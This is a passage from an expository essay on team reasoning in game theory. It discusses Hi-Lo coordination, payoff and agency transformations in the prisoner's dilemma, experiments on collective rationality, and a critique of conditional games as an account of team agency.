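Ann and Bo agree completely about which outcomes are better. But both choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium, just as both choosing High is, because a player who expects the other to choose Low does best by choosing Low too. If Ann thinks Bo will choose High with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 10*q* from High and 1 − *q* from Low, so she should choose High when *q* is above 1/11. Almost anyone would assume that *q* is above 1/11, but it is difficult to derive that assumption from the players' rationality, because Bo has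 a reason to choose High only if he expects Ann to choose it, and Ann has a reason to choose it only if she expects Bo to.

Concern for each other doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both players choose Low. If each player adds λ times the other's payoff to their own, every payoff is multiplied by 1 + λ, so the threshold is still 1/11. Making each player's utility depend on the other's total utility also just multiplies the payoffs, as long as the feedback converges. Dislike of inequality changes nothing, since Ann and Bo always get the same amount. In Rabin's theory, a player who chooses Low when the other does has a kindness of 0, so both choosing Low remains an equilibrium.

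Influence, where one person's preferences depend on another's, doesn't solve a coordination problem by itself either. Suppose Ann wants whatever Bo wants, and Bo most wants them both to choose High. Ann then wants that too, but she wanted it already, and she still has no reason to expect that Bo will choose High.

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, argue that Ann cannot simply start from an estimate of what Bo will do, because she could not justify one. Suppose she believes he will choose High with probability 0.75 and concludes that High is the rational choice. Bo is rational too and can follow her reasoning, so he will choose High with certainty, which contradicts her estimate.

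This argument rules out 0.75, but certainty that both will choose High and certainty that both will choose Low are each consistent, and the players' rationality does not favour either. The argument also applies only to beliefs that Ann derives from rationality alone. If she has seen many people play Hi-Lo, she has ordinary evidence about what they do.

### What should we do?

According to Sugden, Gold and the economist Michael Bacharach, the players reason as a team. Each player asks what the team should do and then does her part, rather than asking what she should do given what the others will probably do.

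Gold and Sugden state the premises of this reasoning explicitly. Suppose Ann and Bo both identify with the pair and want it to do as well as possible, and one action profile is better for the pair than any other. Suppose also that all of this is common knowledge between them (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on). Ann can then conclude that she should choose her part of that profile, which in Hi-Lo is High. Her conclusion is not conditional on Bo choosing High, so she avoids the regress. When the team has only one member, the argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning.

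Bacharach compared team reasoning to taking orders from a director, who works out the best combination of actions for a football team and tells each player what to do. Team reasoners need no director because each player works out the same plan and carries out her own part. Hofmeyr and Ross report that he called this "do-it-yourself direction".

It is tempting to think that giving each player the group's payoff would have the same effect. Gold and Sugden show that it doesn't, using a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 10 for informing on a quiet partner, 8 if both stay quiet, 6 if both inform and 0 for staying quiet alone. Let both players care only about the average of their two payoffs:

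| | Partner stays quiet | Partner informs |
|---|---|---|
| Player stays quiet | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Player informs | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

The dilemma has turned into a game much like Hi-Lo. Mutual silence is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual informing. Gold and Sugden call this change in the numbers a payoff transformation. To reach mutual silence, the players also need an agency transformation. Each must stop treating the other's action as a fact to respond to and start treating both actions as something they choose together.

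### When the partner may not be on the team

In Bacharach's theory, whether people become team reasoners depends on how they happen to see the situation, not on a decision, much as people see either a duck or a rabbit in a well-known drawing. Hi-Lo usually makes people think in terms of "we". The prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her.

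A team reasoner must therefore allow for the possibility that her partner is thinking as an individual. Let ω be the probability that any given player thinks in terms of "we", and suppose that everyone else informs. If team reasoners plan to stay quiet, the pair's expected average in the dilemma above is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

If they plan to inform, the pair gets 6. Staying quiet is the better plan when ω is above 1/2. At ω = 3/4, for example, it gives the pair 6.75. This could explain why some people cooperate in one-off dilemmas and others don't. Gold and Sugden report that 40% to 50% of participants typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously and for money.

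In the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the theory implies something stranger, that a team reasoner should stay quiet even if she is almost certain that her partner will inform on her. This is because the pair averages 1.5 if only one suspect stays quiet, compared with 1 if both inform.

Sugden's version avoids this. His team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others also identify with the team and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies is committed, but it doesn't have to act until the others have joined. Similarly, a team reasoner is ready to pursue the team's objective with the others but may not want to pursue it alone. This is close to what Sen had in mind, since the aim guides what she does but isn't simply one of her own goals.

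### Do we need a new kind of reasoning?

Many economists would say that choosing among equilibria is a familiar problem and doesn't call for a new kind of agent. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the principle that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the alternatives. Adding this principle gives the right prediction in Hi-Lo, but as Colman and colleagues point out, it doesn't follow from the assumption that each player maximises her own expected utility. The natural defence of the principle is that the High equilibrium is best for both players, which is where a team reasoner starts.

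In Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, people coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. If two people win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, they tend to say heads. Simple team reasoning can't explain this, because heads and tails are equally good for the pair. So team reasoners need focal points too, at least to break ties. In Hi-Lo, the payoff of 10 stands out, so a player who merely follows what stands out will choose High without thinking about the team.

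A player could also assume that her partner chooses at random. The probability that the partner chooses High is then 1/2, well above the 1/11 threshold, so High is her best response. Theories in which people reason only a step or two ahead often start from this assumption. People may think this way, though the belief isn't justified when the partner is fully rational.

All of these theories fit the evidence from Hi-Lo itself. Gold and Sugden describe an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 56 Dutch students played two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version, and the ratio was 10 to 9 in the other. In each version, 54 students chose High.

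Gold and Sugden quote Binmore's objection that anyone who finds cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He treats payoffs as summaries of what people choose, so he would say that a player who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

Gold and Sugden accept that a player who thinks as an individual should inform. They say the payoffs in the table describe what she wants when she thinks that way, and that different payoffs apply when she thinks as part of the pair. Binmore could put those payoffs in a table too, but it would be the one with 8, 5 and 6, where mutual informing is still an equilibrium, so he would also need a principle for selecting an equilibrium. His reply and equilibrium selection can therefore explain cooperation together, but in this game neither can do so alone.

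### Experiments on collective rationality

To distinguish team reasoning from equilibrium selection, Colman and colleagues used games in which the best outcome for the pair is not an equilibrium. Their 81 participants, mostly students at the University of Leicester, played nine games with anonymous partners. In each of two experiments, they received money for one game picked at random.

In the first experiment, each participant chose among five ways of giving money to herself and her partner, and her partner did the same. Each person received the total from both choices. The choices were presented with different stories, one of which was about raising funds for charity, although the players kept the money. The option best for the pair gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, and the option best for the chooser gave £6 and £4. In this story, 59% of participants chose the option best for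 the pair, and 35% chose the one best for themselves. In a story about campaigning against genetically modified crops, the figures were 49% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other stories, about a prize draw and a game of poker, were meant to encourage individual thinking. In those, 23% and 22% chose the option best for the pair, while 54% and 59% chose the one best for themselves.

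Sympathy could explain the charity result, but a fixed degree of sympathy can't explain the difference between stories. In the charity story, choosing the pair's best option costs a participant £1 and gives her partner £2 more, so it appeals to anyone who values her partner's money more than half as much as her own (but not so much that she would give away nearly everything). The same £1 sacrifice gives the partner £4 more in the prize draw and £3 more in poker, yet far fewer people made it in those games. The stories changed either how much participants cared about their partners or whether they thought of themselves as a pair.

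The second experiment had no stories. Each of its five games offered three actions, here called C, D and E. The pair does best when both players choose C, but the only equilibrium is for both to choose E. The last column adds the best response to a partner who chooses at random, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | C (best for the pair) | D | E (equilibrium) | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
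| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority chose C in every game, although its lead over E was statistically significant only in games 1, 3 and 4. The best response to a random partner, shown in the last column, accounts for much of the remaining variation. C was by far the most popular in the game where it was also that response, and in the other games that response was either the runner-up or tied with C. Some participants were probably reasoning as a team while others made a simple guess about their partners.

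However, simple guessing doesn't explain most choices of C. Between 76% and 88% of those who chose C expected their partners to choose it too. Given that expectation, each could have earned £1 more by choosing something else. Colman and colleagues conclude that these players deliberately put the pair's total payoff ahead of their own.

The participants gave up money, but that doesn't establish team reasoning. Taking the extra £1 would have cost the partner £3 in four of the games and £2 in game 3. Someone who expected her partner to choose C, and gave her partner's money a weight somewhat above 1/2, would have chosen C in all five games while still reasoning as an individual. Colman and colleagues show that such weights cannot solve Hi-Lo, but their experiments used other games, in which sympathy for the partner can explain choosing C.

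Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden ran a later test in 2010 using coordination games, where sympathy makes little difference. They compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players guess what others would be inclined to pick and respond to that. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so they concluded that how people reason depends on the context. The evidence so far makes it likely that some people sometimes reason as a team, but doesn't give a reliable rule for predicting when.

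### Do conditional games explain team reasoning?

Hofmeyr and Ross accept that people act as members of teams but doubt that reasoning is usually what leads them to do so. They cite experiments in which children as young as 14 months help adults with tasks without being promised a reward. They argue that a theory of team agency should cover such cases as well as deliberate planning, and that Stirling's conditional games cover both.

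In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative player influences an exploitative one. The cooperative player's utilities are 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.3 for exploiting her partner, 0.1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Without her influence, the second player would give exploitation twice the weight of cooperation. But he wants to cooperate if he supposes that she most wants cooperation. With her influence, his utility is 0.69 for mutual cooperation and 0.18 for exploiting her. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection.

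This is a change of preference, and Binmore could accept all of it. Hofmeyr and Ross themselves say that an ordinary payoff table of the players' final preferences would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

They regard Hi-Lo as the real test. Suppose Bo influences Ann, and divide the payoffs by 11 so that they add up to 1, as Stirling requires. Bo's utility is 10/11 if both choose High and 1/11 if both choose Low. Ann wants both to choose High if Bo most wants that, and both to choose Low if he most wants that. With his influence included, her utilities are also 10/11 and 1/11. This is the original game with smaller payoffs, so it still has both equilibria.

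Hofmeyr and Ross use the group ordering to select High. The group score is highest, at 10/11, when both players choose High, and each player's own total is also highest for High, so this outcome is what Stirling calls a consensus. Hofmeyr and Ross expect players to choose High when they consider the group's interests as well as their own.

The solution depends entirely on that last step. Ann's total of 10/11 for High is the sum of the group scores for High with each of Bo's actions, which are 10/11 and 0. She will get 10/11 from High only if Bo also chooses it, and she started out not knowing whether he would. If she chooses High because the group ranks the outcome where both choose High first, she is finding the best profile and doing her part in it, as a team reasoner does, and the conditional preferences did not give her that reason.

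Conditional games are more general in other respects. They can represent groups whose members disagree or compete, and they don't require players to see themselves as a team. Lerique (2022), in *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, likewise says that in conditional game theory "team agency is not needed". He adds that players may have to communicate a lot to learn one another's conditional preferences, whereas team reasoners only need to understand the game and consider themselves a team.

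So Hofmeyr and Ross have shown how influence can give people preferences that suit a team, but not how it changes who is choosing. An experimenter could try to separate the two by telling Ann that Bo still wants them both to choose High but has stopped thinking of them as a pair. Her conditional preferences and the consensus would stay the same, but on Sugden's account, she would lose her reason for choosing High as a member of the team and would have to guess what Bo will do.
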